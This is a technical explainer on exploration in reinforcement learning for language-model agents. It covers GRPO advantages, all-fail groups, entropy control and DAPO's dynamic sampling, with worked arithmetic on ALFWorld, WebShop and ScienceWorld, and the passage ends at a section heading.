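# Exploration in reinforcement learning for language-model agents when successes are rare, and what sampling-based remedies cost

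## How language-model agents learn from their own attempts

Reinforcement learning methods train a system on its own attempts. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, date the large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to InstructGPT in 2022. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly issues commands to an environment, such as a website, a code repository or a simulated house, and reads what comes back.

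With this approach, the model can learn only from what it happens to try. Researchers call this trying *exploration*. On a task that the model almost never completes, nearly every attempt scores zero, and the model learns nothing from comparing attempts that all score zero. The best-known remedies use more computation to sample extra attempts, then discard the uninformative ones and train on the rest. Other remedies change where an attempt begins, what the model sees while it works, or how the attempt is scored. All of these remedies modify the same basic training step, which is easiest to follow on a concrete task.

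### One training step in a simulated house

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text simulation of household chores that has become a standard testbed for agents. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) show a complete ALFWorld run by a 7-billion-parameter model they trained. The model's goal is to heat an egg and put it on a countertop.

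The model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over what to write next given the text so far. A *task* is one problem with its prompt, environment and checker. In one household task, the policy receives at every turn the goal, its two most recent observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of valid commands. It writes some reasoning and then one command. In the example run, the agent finds no egg in the fridge or on the first countertop, then finds three on the other countertop. It takes one, opens the microwave, heats the egg and carries it to a countertop. The run took ten of the fifty allowed turns.

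A *rollout* is one complete attempt of this kind, and a *trajectory* is the record of it. The checker gives no reward until the rollout ends, when it gives an *outcome reward* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one rollout of the current policy succeeds at a task. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds.

A training step uses many rollouts. Feng and colleagues drew 16 tasks at a time and ran eight rollouts on each, using 128 copies of the house in parallel. They then updated the policy and repeated the process with new rollouts. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two H100 GPUs, each iteration took about six minutes, so the full run of 150 iterations took roughly 15 hours and used 19,200 rollouts. Training with GRPO, the method described next, raised the share of ALFWorld tasks the model completed from 4.1% to 72.8%.

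### From a score to a change in the weights

The *policy gradient* is the rule that turns scores into changes in the model's weights. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, write it for an agent that acts over several turns as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{k}\sum_{t} A_k^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\!\left(y_k^t\mid h_k,\,y_k^{<t}\right)\right]$$

Here J is the expected reward, θ is the weights, τ is a trajectory, y with its indices is token t of turn k, and h is everything that came before that turn. For each token the policy wrote, the update moves the weights in the direction that makes the token more probable if the rollout went better than expected, and in the opposite direction if it went worse. The *advantage*, A, measures how much better or worse it went. Text from the environment has no term in the sum because the policy did not write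 it.

"Better than expected" needs a yardstick. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard method, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a *group* of G rollouts for the same task and compares them with one another:

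$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.331. The successful rollout's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failed rollout's advantage is (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. Other numbers of successes give the following values.

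| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every numerator is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Every term in the policy gradient is then 0, so the eight rollouts use compute but contribute nothing to learning. This is an *all-fail group*. Eight successes also produce a zero gradient, and *uniform group* covers both cases. A *mixed group* has at least one success and one failure, and only mixed groups change the policy. On hard tasks most groups can be all-fail, which is why methods such as DAPO discard uniform groups and sample replacements.

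The formula gives a rare success a large weight, but Feng and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation also inflates the updates from very hard and very easy tasks. When they left the division out, results improved on WebShop and on some of the harder ALFWorld chores, while the overall ALFWorld score hardly changed.

Plain GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In the egg run, the model's reasoning at the eighth turn described the egg as being on the countertop, although the agent had been carrying it since the fifth turn. The next command was still correct and the run succeeded, so plain GRPO would reinforce the mistaken sentence along with everything else. It would also penalize good early moves in a run that fails late.

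The reward is also rarely a pure 1 or 0. Feng and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a success, which changes nothing because the mean and the standard deviation scale together. They also subtracted 0.1 for an invalid command, which can matter much more. If the penalty enters the total that the group compares, as their definition of the return implies, then a group of eight failures is no longer uniform when one of them contains an invalid command. That rollout gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. The policy then gets a full-strength update toward valid commands but learns nothing about heating eggs.

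### Keeping the updates under control

GRPO keeps several safeguards from PPO. One is the *importance ratio*, which corrects for changes in the policy since the rollouts were sampled. Trainers usually split a batch into smaller pieces and update the policy after each, so by the second piece the policy differs slightly from the one that produced the rollouts. The ratio is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and the update weights the token by this ratio.

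*Clipping* limits how far one batch can push. For each token GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where ρ is the importance ratio. With ε at 0.2, a token from a successful rollout stops gaining once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a token from a failed rollout stops losing once its probability has fallen by a fifth.

The *KL penalty* limits how far the model drifts over the whole run, whereas clipping acts on a single batch. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainer keeps a frozen reference copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning, and subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the objective. The multiple was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.01 in the ALFWorld runs of Feng and colleagues. The penalty doesn't always prevent drift. Shi and colleagues traced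 a GRPO run on ALFWorld in which the divergence climbed above 10 after step 200, clipping affected 30% of the tokens, and the reward stalled near 0.4. GRPO reached 0.72 in their main results on the same testbed with a model of the same size, so the traced run may have been unlucky.

*Entropy* measures how varied the policy's choices are. When it is very low, the eight rollouts in a group are nearly identical and succeed or fail together. When it is very high, the text becomes incoherent. Shi and colleagues argue that groups full of failures raise entropy because training lowers the probability of the wrong tokens and, with too few successes to reinforce the right ones, that probability spreads over all the other tokens. They call this rise "entropy collapse", though most authors use that phrase for a fall. However, advantages within a group sum to zero, so the failures don't have more total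 weight than the successes. In the one-in-eight example, the single success has an advantage of +2.65 and the seven failures have a combined advantage of −2.65. If the failures still have the larger effect, the cause must be the gradients that these advantages multiply.

Data are *on-policy* when the current policy produced them by itself, under the conditions it will face in use. Otherwise they are *off-policy*, as when an older version of the policy or another model wrote them, or when the current policy wrote them with a hint in its prompt that will be absent in use. Many remedies for rare successes produce off-policy data. Shi and colleagues varied how often the sampling policy was refreshed to match the policy being trained. On grade-school mathematics problems, GRPO's score rose from 0.474 with a refresh at every step to 0.712 with one every 20 steps. On ALFWorld, the score was 0.720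 with a refresh at every step, 0.389 with one every 10 steps (training collapsed) and 0.742 with one every 20. A collapse at 10 but not at 20 looks more like run-to-run luck than a steady effect of staleness, but it could not have been predicted from the mathematics result.

### ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld

Most of the evidence on agents comes from three text environments. ALFWorld has six kinds of chore, such as cleaning an object and putting it away or examining something under a lamp, with 3,553 training tasks in the original release. It tests search and planning because the agent has to find the object, often behind closed doors or in closed drawers, and then carry out the steps in the right order. When a command fails, the agent sees only the message "Nothing happens."

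Shridhar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on ALFWorld in 2020 and gave up. Their agent built commands token by token, and they estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10⁴⁴. They trained it to imitate a scripted expert instead. A pretrained language model with the valid commands listed in its prompt does not face that obstacle, but a whole sequence of sensible commands is still hard to find by chance.

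Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built WebShop, a mock online store with 1.18 million real products. The agent gets one of 12,087 written requests, searches the store, clicks through pages, picks options such as size and colour, and buys a product. It then receives a reward from 0 to 1, which is the share of requested attributes, options and price limit that the product satisfies, scaled down if the product is of the wrong type. A request for a shirt with two attributes, a colour and a price limit has four parts, so a shirt that is wrong only in colour earns 0.75. Only a reward of 1 counts as success, which human experts reached on about 60% of requests. Feng and colleagues used success alone as the training reward, without the partial scores that could have been used to distinguish between failures.

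*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) tests agents on 30 kinds of primary-school science experiment across ten locations. To find out whether a fork conducts electricity, for example, the agent must fetch it from the kitchen, wire it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb in the workshop, look at the bulb, and put the fork in the correct box. At each step the agent can choose from about 200,000 combinations of action and object, though few make sense, and the original runs lasted up to 100 steps. The agent earns a score between 0 and 1 by completing subgoals. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes ScienceWorld as needing more common sense than ALFWorld, even though its objects turn up in fewer places. It is also by far the hardest of the three benchmarks for trained agents. Shi and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with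 GRPO earned average rewards of 0.933 on ALFWorld, 0.709 on WebShop and 0.378 on ScienceWorld.

Scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. Results for GRPO on ALFWorld are similar with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where Feng and colleagues report 72.8%, Shi and colleagues report 72.0%, and *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 75.8%. But with the 7-billion-parameter model, Feng and colleagues report 77.6% and Shi and colleagues report 93.3%. This 15.7-point gap is larger than most of the gains reported for new methods, so only comparisons within a single paper are reasonably reliable. The basic training setup has stayed the same, and *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) still uses 16 groups of eight, with 50 turns for ALFWorld and 15 for WebShop.

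### How agents differ from single-answer mathematics

GRPO was first used for mathematics, and much of the evidence about rare successes still comes from there. A mathematics rollout is usually one long answer, in which the model adds each new token to the end of the text and nothing else changes. An agent also issues commands, often as *tool calls* that run a program or query a service. These commands change something outside the text, such as a file or a shopping basket, and the response may vary from one try to the next.

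The number of tokens a group uses depends on the length of each attempt as well as the number of attempts. In *DeepSeekMath*, each question got 64 attempts of at most 1,024 tokens, so a group stayed under 66,000 tokens. Eight ALFWorld rollouts that use all 50 turns at 512 tokens each can reach about 205,000, though typical runs are shorter. Shi and colleagues measured GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 114 turns and 44,000 tokens on ALFWorld, compared with 10 turns and 16,000 tokens on mathematics. These figures appear to be totals for a group of eight, which would mean about 14 turns per rollout on ALFWorld and slightly more than one on mathematics.

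Rollouts that used more tokens did not always take longer. In the same measurements with a newer 4-billion-parameter model, rollouts took 714 seconds per training step on ALFWorld and 1,148 seconds on mathematics. ALFWorld is a text game that responds almost instantly, so writing a long proof can easily take longer than completing one of its household tasks.

On real software, each rollout needs its own isolated copy of the environment so that one agent's edits do not spoil another's work. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* quotes a team training coding agents that started 512 containers (sealed-off copies of a working computer system) at every iteration and crashed the program that managed them. The developers of GLM-5.2, a recent model, went back from GRPO to PPO for long tasks, partly because their system splits very long trajectories into pieces, so rollouts of the same task yield different numbers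 of pieces to train on. Rollouts also finish at very different times. Under GRPO with groups of eight, a group in which every rollout fails a coding task occupies eight containers until the slowest rollout ends and produces zero gradient.

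## Why independent attempts rarely succeed on hard tasks

A language model explores by sampling each token from the policy's probabilities. When a model only writes text, this sampling is the only source of randomness, as Yang and colleagues note in their survey. An agent's environment may add more, but the agent cannot control it. Two rollouts of the same task therefore differ mainly in which tokens were sampled, and a behaviour with a very low probability under the policy will almost never appear.

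Trainers can make the draws more varied with a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the sampler uses the policy's own probabilities, and a higher temperature moves them closer together. This makes unlikely commands more probable whether or not they are useful. In ALFWorld, for example, a higher temperature doesn't specifically favor cupboards the agent hasn't opened.

### How errors multiply over a long task

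Suppose that a task takes T decisions, that the policy gets each one right with probability q, and that a single wrong decision ruins the attempt. If the decisions are independent, the pass rate is

$$p=q^T$$

| Probability of a right decision (q) | 10 decisions | 30 decisions | 150 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 22% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 4.2% | 1 in 7 million |
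| 0.8 | 11% | 0.12% | 1 in 340 trillion |

A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 30-step task on only about 4% of attempts. At 80%, it succeeds about once in 800 attempts. The last column shows a realistic task length for coding agents. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports a median of 150 steps per run before reinforcement learning.

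By the same arithmetic, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 over 30 decisions multiplies the pass rate by 34. Progress can therefore be fast once there are some successes to reinforce, but the first ones are hard to get.

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, work out how long that takes in a simple model. An agent has to pass through a chain of H states. In each state it moves forward with probability ε and otherwise stays put, and it has only H moves. One rollout succeeds with probability ε^H, so with groups of K rollouts the expected number of groups up to the first success is

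$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\varepsilon^H)^K}\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon^{-H}}{K}$$

With ε at 0.8, 30 states and groups of eight, the agent needs about 101 groups, or roughly 800 rollouts, to get its first success. With ε at 0.5, it needs about 134 million groups. This assumes the policy stays fixed until that first success. In a real run, successes on other tasks change the weights and may raise ε on this one.

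Most real tasks leave more room for mistakes than this chain, where the agent has no spare moves and fails if it wastes one. Suppose the chain has ten states and ε is 0.3. About six attempts in a million succeed with exactly ten moves, but 96% succeed with 50, because the agent can then waste up to 40 moves and still finish. ALFWorld is closer to the second case, since the egg run needed only ten of its 50 turns even with two fruitless searches. The relevant T is therefore the number of decisions that the agent can't undo, such as buying the wrong shirt in WebShop, which ends the episode.

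Many tasks also have several routes to success. For example, different patches can pass the same software tests. The pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes that work, and it depends on the task, the model and the model's token limit.

The assumption of independent decisions is also doubtful, because an agent that misreads the goal at the start can carry the misreading through every later step. Most failed runs on DeepSWE didn't go wrong this way, however. Of the base model's 83 failed runs, 59% passed at least 80% of the tests for the requested change, and the median failed run passed 86%. One common failure was to build most of a feature but omit one required constraint. An outcome reward gives all of these runs zero, the same as a run that did nothing.

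### How often a group contains both outcomes

GRPO learns only from mixed groups. All G rollouts of a task fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. Both can't happen at once, so the probability of a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) derives the chance of a uniform group from the same two cases.

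| Pass rate (p) | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task with a pass rate of 0.99 produces as few mixed groups as a task with a pass rate of 0.01. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on long-horizon agents, calls the probability of a mixed group "signal coverage" and notes that it collapses on hard tasks early in training and on mastered tasks late in training. A group of eight successes comes from a task the policy can already do, but a group of eight failures contains no successful trajectory to reinforce, which is why *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) treats exploration as the central problem on hard agent tasks.

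At low pass rates, doubling the group size nearly doubles the chance of a mixed group, but it also doubles the number of rollouts per group, so the trainer gets about as many mixed groups per rollout as before.

Combining the two formulas shows how quickly the signal disappears as q falls. On a task with 30 decisions that must all be correct, a group of eight is mixed 86% of the time when q is 0.95, 29% when it is 0.9, and 1% when it is 0.8. The usual ALFWorld setup has 16 groups of eight in each batch. If every task had a pass rate of 1%, an average training step would contain 1.2 mixed groups, and 28% of steps would contain none.

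### All-fail groups in real training runs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the base model's ability, the checker marked answers only right or wrong, and there were no easier tasks to start from. Every attempt in every group failed, so the policy stayed essentially the same and the whole run was in effect repeated sampling from the untrained model. At 128 rollouts per step, for example, that would be almost 20,000 attempts without a success.

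The reward began to rise when Verma switched to an easier starting task and built up from there. Verma now samples a few groups before training to check that some contain both successes and failures, and decides in advance when to stop a run that shows no successes. A run's settings can also prevent success. In another of Verma's runs, on an arithmetic puzzle, a 256-token limit cut off every answer before the end, and raising the limit to 1,024 fixed this.

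However, zero reward at most steps doesn't prove that a model has stopped learning. Verma also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. About 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma had already drafted the order to stop the run. But the steps with both successes and failures had an average reward of 0.48, and the model was learning from them. On a task with a very low but nonzero pass rate, the first success can also come suddenly after many steps without reward.

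For agents, several papers report how groups were composed during training, and the shares are less extreme. In *Where to Start, How to Move*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where an agent answers requests by calling software tools over several turns. The share of all-fail groups was 43% at the first recorded point and still 23% at the end of training. Yang, Cai and colleagues sampled 1,280 groups from five stages of one ALFWorld run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 358 were all-fail. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) gives the composition of 1,920 groups in each of two training runs for agents that converse with a user. *SWE-growth* (2026) compares two group sizes for software-engineering agents.

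| Source | Agent task | Group size | All-fail groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Tool use | 16 | 43% at first, 23% at the end | – |
| Yang, Cai and colleagues | ALFWorld | 8 | 28% | – |
| *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* | Conversations with a user | 8 | 27.6% and 20.0% | 60.7% and 69.0% |
| *SWE-growth* | Software engineering | 4 | – | 49.4% |
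| *SWE-growth* | Software engineering | 8 | – | 55.3% |

In these runs, every attempt failed in between a fifth and two fifths of the groups. Where the papers give the share of groups with both successes and failures, it was around half or more. These cases are probably favourable, because researchers tend to pick tasks on which their model sometimes succeeds, and few write up runs in which the model never started to learn.

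### When every attempt repeats the same mistake

Before training, Kim and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 38% on this kind of BFCL task. If every task had a pass rate of 38%, all 16 attempts would fail in about one group in 2,000. At the first recorded point, however, all 16 failed in 43% of groups.

The explanation is that the pass rate differs greatly from task to task. Kim and colleagues gave the untrained model three attempts at each test task. It passed 38% of all the attempts, and the share of tasks with at least one success was also 38%. This can only happen if every task had either three successes or none. (Trainers often sample at a lower temperature for tests than for training, so the test results may exaggerate the split.)

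Rollouts of the same task are independent draws from the policy, so the mixed-group formula is exact when p is that task's pass rate. It is inaccurate when p is an average over many tasks. If the policy makes a systematic error on one task, all 16 rollouts share it, and that task's pass rate is close to zero regardless of the average.

For example, two sets of tasks can both have an average pass rate of 10%. In the even set, every task has a pass rate of 10%. In the uneven set, half the tasks have a pass rate of 20% and the rest are impossible for the current policy. With groups of eight attempts, 57% of groups are mixed in the even set and 42% in the uneven one. With groups of 16, the shares are 81% and 49%. Doubling the attempts adds 24 points in the even set but only 7 in the uneven one, because half of the extra attempts go to tasks where they can't succeed. The uneven set always gives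 fewer mixed groups because the probability of a mixed group is a concave function of p.

The results in *SWE-growth* look like the uneven set. Going from four to eight rollouts raised the share of mixed groups from 49.4% to only 55.3%. If every task had the same pass rate, the share would have risen to about 74%. Some tasks the agent failed on every attempt, even though a stronger teacher model solved them at least half the time. Four more attempts from the same starting point only reduced the share of these tasks from 23.3% to 22.8%. Kim and colleagues similarly point out that when DAPO samples new groups to replace uniform ones, the new attempts come from the same policy and can all fail again.

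Yang, Cai and colleagues ran an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model through 27 ALFWorld games and ranked the valid commands by their probability at 463 decision points. At 38.9% of these points, the most probable command changed nothing the agent could observe. Typically, it was a command to look around again or check the inventory. When they split the ranking into top, middle and low bands, all of the commands that changed nothing were in the top band, while 83.2% of the commands that changed something were in the other two.

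Chance accounts for part of that second figure, since two of the three bands would hold many of the useful commands anyway. A command that changes something also isn't necessarily a step toward the goal. Still, the pattern explains how a policy can use up its 50 turns without making progress. It tends to persist because groups in which every attempt fails give no gradient to correct it. Yang, Cai and colleagues call this a "credit trap".

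Another experiment changed the sampling directly, making the idle commands less likely and the middle and low bands more likely. Over a short training run of 30 epochs, the best success rate rose from 19.5% to 25.8%. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run with one random seed, but it suggests that some of the failures came from how the policy sampled rather than from a complete lack of ability.

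### How training narrows the search

Training can make the attempts more alike. A sampler draws probable tokens more often, so most of the tokens that a success reinforces were already probable. Training only on successes, as in rejection sampling, can also reduce entropy.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models on mathematics, reports that entropy fell quickly in its first runs with PPO and GRPO, and that the sampled answers in some groups became nearly identical. It attributes part of the fall to clipping, the rule that limits how far one batch can change a token's probability.

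The usual clip of 0.2 lets a token's probability rise by at most 20% in a single batch, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit is 1.08. Since this is above 1, the clip doesn't stop the token from rising to 0.999. The team found that the tokens hitting the upper limit during training had an average probability below 0.2.

*Clip-Higher* remedies this by raising only the upper limit, from 0.2 to 0.28, so the rare token's probability can now rise to 0.0128. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because a looser one would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero, and the sampler could then never draw them again.

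The difference per batch is small, but it compounds. A token whose probability rises by the maximum in every batch needs about 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and about 16 under the new one. Each of these batches also has to contain a successful rollout that used the token. Clip-Higher therefore helps a rare behaviour become more common after it has worked, but does nothing on a task where every rollout fails. It also has no effect when a trainer makes only one update per batch, because the policy is still the one that produced the rollouts. DAPO used 16 updates per batch.

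With Clip-Higher, entropy stayed higher. When the team added Clip-Higher to a version that already had another fix, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 36 to 38. The complete system reached 50, compared with 30 for plain GRPO. The team added the changes one after another, so the two-point gain from Clip-Higher may depend on the order. These results all come from mathematics problems with a single answer. On an agent that used a search engine, Verma saw entropy collapse by step 30 and found that Clip-Higher alone was not enough to fix it.

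### Entropy in agents that act over many turns

In agents, entropy doesn't always fall steadily. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EPO*, trained agents on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, where a task can take more than 30 turns. Under PPO, entropy swung up and down while the reward stayed flat, a pattern they call the "exploration-exploitation cascade failure". Ideally, an agent would try many things in the early turns and then carry out its plan reliably in later ones. But the same weights produce every turn, so an update that makes the early turns more varied does the same to the late ones, and a reward given only at the end can't correct either separately.

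They tested this by giving early turns a larger entropy bonus than late turns. Early-turn entropy was nearly identical to that in a run with equal bonuses, which supports their account. Their evidence on the late turns is less clear, because they describe the late-turn curves as nearly identical in one place and as falling too fast with the uneven bonus in another.

Their method, Entropy-regularized Policy Optimization (EPO), keeps entropy close to its own past average. For each token it adds the penalty

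$$\max(0,\ \kappa_l\bar H-H)+\max(0,\ H-\kappa_r\bar H)$$

where H is the token's entropy, H̄ is the average over all earlier training steps, and the two κ values set the lower and upper edges of an allowed band. Inside the band the penalty is zero. EPO also includes an ordinary entropy bonus, and the penalty is strongest early in training.

The average success rates after convergence were as follows.

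| Environment and model | Method | Without EPO | With EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, 7 billion parameters | PPO | 38.4% | 96.8% |
| ScienceWorld, 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion parameters | PPO | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 63.3% | 75.8% |

GRPO reached 81.6% on ScienceWorld without EPO, so long tasks and late rewards don't always make entropy unstable. EPO's large gain for PPO on the same tasks is therefore weaker evidence about agents in general than it might seem. The 12.5-point gain for GRPO on ALFWorld is better evidence that EPO's penalty is useful with the method most agent researchers use.

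Stabilizing entropy isn't always enough to prevent training from crashing. *Turn-PPO* (2025) examines GRPO runs on WebShop that kept crashing when the model reasoned before acting. Entropy collapse was the first suspected cause, but the crashes continued after several changes to GRPO, including more varied training batches. *Turn-PPO* instead attributes the crashes to GRPO's use of the same advantage for every turn in a rollout and to its very noisy advantage estimates when a task has many turns.

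The entropy of an agent's whole output can be a poor measure of exploration, because most of the output at each turn is reasoning and only the short command at the end affects the environment. Eight rollouts can reason differently and still all go to the same fridge. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, therefore measured *action entropy*, the average entropy of the command tokens alone. On ALFWorld, action entropy was generally lower when the model had written out its reasoning first. Often the reasoning had already named the command, which left little to vary when the command was sampled.

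They then trained agents with and without the reasoning step and compared success rates.

| Method and model size | ALFWorld, with reasoning | ALFWorld, without | WebShop, with reasoning | WebShop, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 83.6% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| DAPO, 1.5 billion | 70.5% | 78.9% | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| PPO, 1.5 billion | 64.6% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| GRPO, 7 billion | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.1% | 72.9% |
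| DAPO, 7 billion | 78.7% | 83.2% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| PPO, 7 billion | 80.4% | 82.3% | 68.7% | 67.4% |

GRPO and DAPO did better without reasoning in every case, by up to 10.8 points. Models trained only to imitate examples got much worse without it, with the smaller one falling from 39.7% to 19.9% on ALFWorld. So reasoning helps a model that is not exploring but seems to hinder one that is. However, PPO did slightly worse without reasoning in three of its four comparisons, which would be surprising if low action entropy were the only cause. Removing the reasoning also makes each rollout much shorter, so the reward applies to fewer tokens, which may explain part of the gain for GRPO and DAPO.

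In the first stage of training with Zhang and Zhang's method, Act-before-Reasoning (ActRe), the agent writes its command before its reasoning, and the sampler uses a higher temperature for the tokens where commands branch. In the second stage, the agent returns to the usual order and reasons first. On ALFWorld, the smaller model succeeded 83% of the time with ActRe and 73% with GRPO, while the larger model succeeded 86% of the time with ActRe and 78% with GRPO. On WebShop, the smaller model's success rate was 64% with ActRe and 57% with GRPO, and the larger model's was 69% and 65%.

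Doubling the temperature for all tokens, from 0.6 to 1.2, did far less. It added two points on ALFWorld at both model sizes and slightly lowered success on WebShop, probably because most of the extra variety went into the reasoning. However, GRPO with no reasoning did about as well as ActRe on ALFWorld, at 83.6% and 86.8%, and beat it on WebShop with the larger model, at 72.9% to 69%. Zhang and Zhang argue for keeping the reasoning because it helps the agent on tasks it hasn't seen before.

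## Dynamic sampling in DAPO

Uniform groups take up part of the training batch without changing the policy. *DAPO* (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization), the March 2025 paper that introduced Clip-Higher, also introduced the best-known way to keep them out. Its *dynamic sampling* rule discards uniform groups and draws more tasks until the batch contains only mixed groups.

### The algorithm step by step

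The published algorithm repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the training set.
2. Save a copy of the current policy, which will produce the rollouts.
3. Sample G rollouts for each task.
4. Score each rollout. DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which leads to the same advantages as 1 and 0.
5. Discard every group in which all the answers are correct or all are wrong, and add the other groups to a buffer.
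6. If the buffer is not yet full, go back to step 1 and draw more tasks.
7. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages within each group and update the policy.

The policy isn't updated until the buffer is full, however many rounds of sampling that takes, so every group in the batch comes from the same policy. A discarded task stays in the training set, so the trainer may draw it again later, when the policy may be better at it.

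In step 6, DAPO replaces a failed task with other tasks after one group of attempts. It does not immediately sample another group for the same task, although later papers sometimes describe the rule that way. If it did, a task with a pass rate of 0.01 would need about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 rollouts, to produce one mixed group. On a task the policy can't solve at all, sampling would never stop.

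The filter in step 5 checks only whether answers are correct and ignores the rest of the reward. DAPO also penalizes answers longer than 16,384 tokens, by up to one point, so sixteen wrong answers of different lengths can have different rewards and nonzero advantages. The filter still discards them. In mathematics this removes only training signal about length, but for an agent it can remove training signal about how to write a valid command, which matters on ALFWorld.

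In plain GRPO, the KL penalty still acts on uniform groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates this effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on 190 competition problems that the model either always or never solved in 512 rollouts per problem. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty drove the updates, which held the policy in place without making it more capable. DAPO has no KL penalty, so its uniform groups don't have this effect.

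### What the filter protects

DAPO's dynamic sampling was mainly meant to address tasks that had become too easy. During training, the share of problems that the model solved on every attempt kept growing, so fewer groups in each batch contributed to the gradient.

If half the groups in a batch are uniform, the average gradient is half as large, and its random error is about 41% larger relative to its size, because only half as many groups are informative. DAPO's optimizer, AdamW, divides its updates by the recent size of the gradient, which offsets much of the shrinkage but not the extra noise. Dynamic sampling keeps the number of informative groups constant.

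Dynamic sampling does much less for hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a pool have a pass rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.01. The trainer samples groups of eight and needs 16 mixed groups to fill its batch.

| | Easier tasks (p = 0.5) | Hard tasks (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a group is mixed | 99.2% | 7.7% |
| Groups sampled, on average | 15.0 | 15.0 |
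| Groups kept, on average | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| Share of the batch | 93% | 7% |

About 53% of all groups are mixed, so the trainer needs about 1.9 times as many rollouts as it would without the filter, or 239 instead of 128. Hard tasks make up half of the pool but only 7% of the batch.

Plain GRPO has the same imbalance, but it is harder to see because an unfiltered batch of 16 groups contains eight hard tasks on average. Only 0.6 of them produce a mixed group, and the others have no effect on the policy. DAPO gets 1.2 hard mixed groups per batch by sampling 1.9 times as much, so both methods need about 207 rollouts from this pool for each hard mixed group. Dynamic sampling therefore makes each update less noisy, but it doesn't help the policy find solutions to hard tasks faster. Tasks with a pass rate of zero never enter DAPO's batch.

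Later in training, the easier tasks may reach a pass rate of 0.99 while the hard ones stay at 0.01. Each half then produces mixed groups 7.7% of the time, so hard tasks again make up half of the batch, but filling it takes about 13 times as many rollouts as an unfiltered batch.

### Results on mathematics

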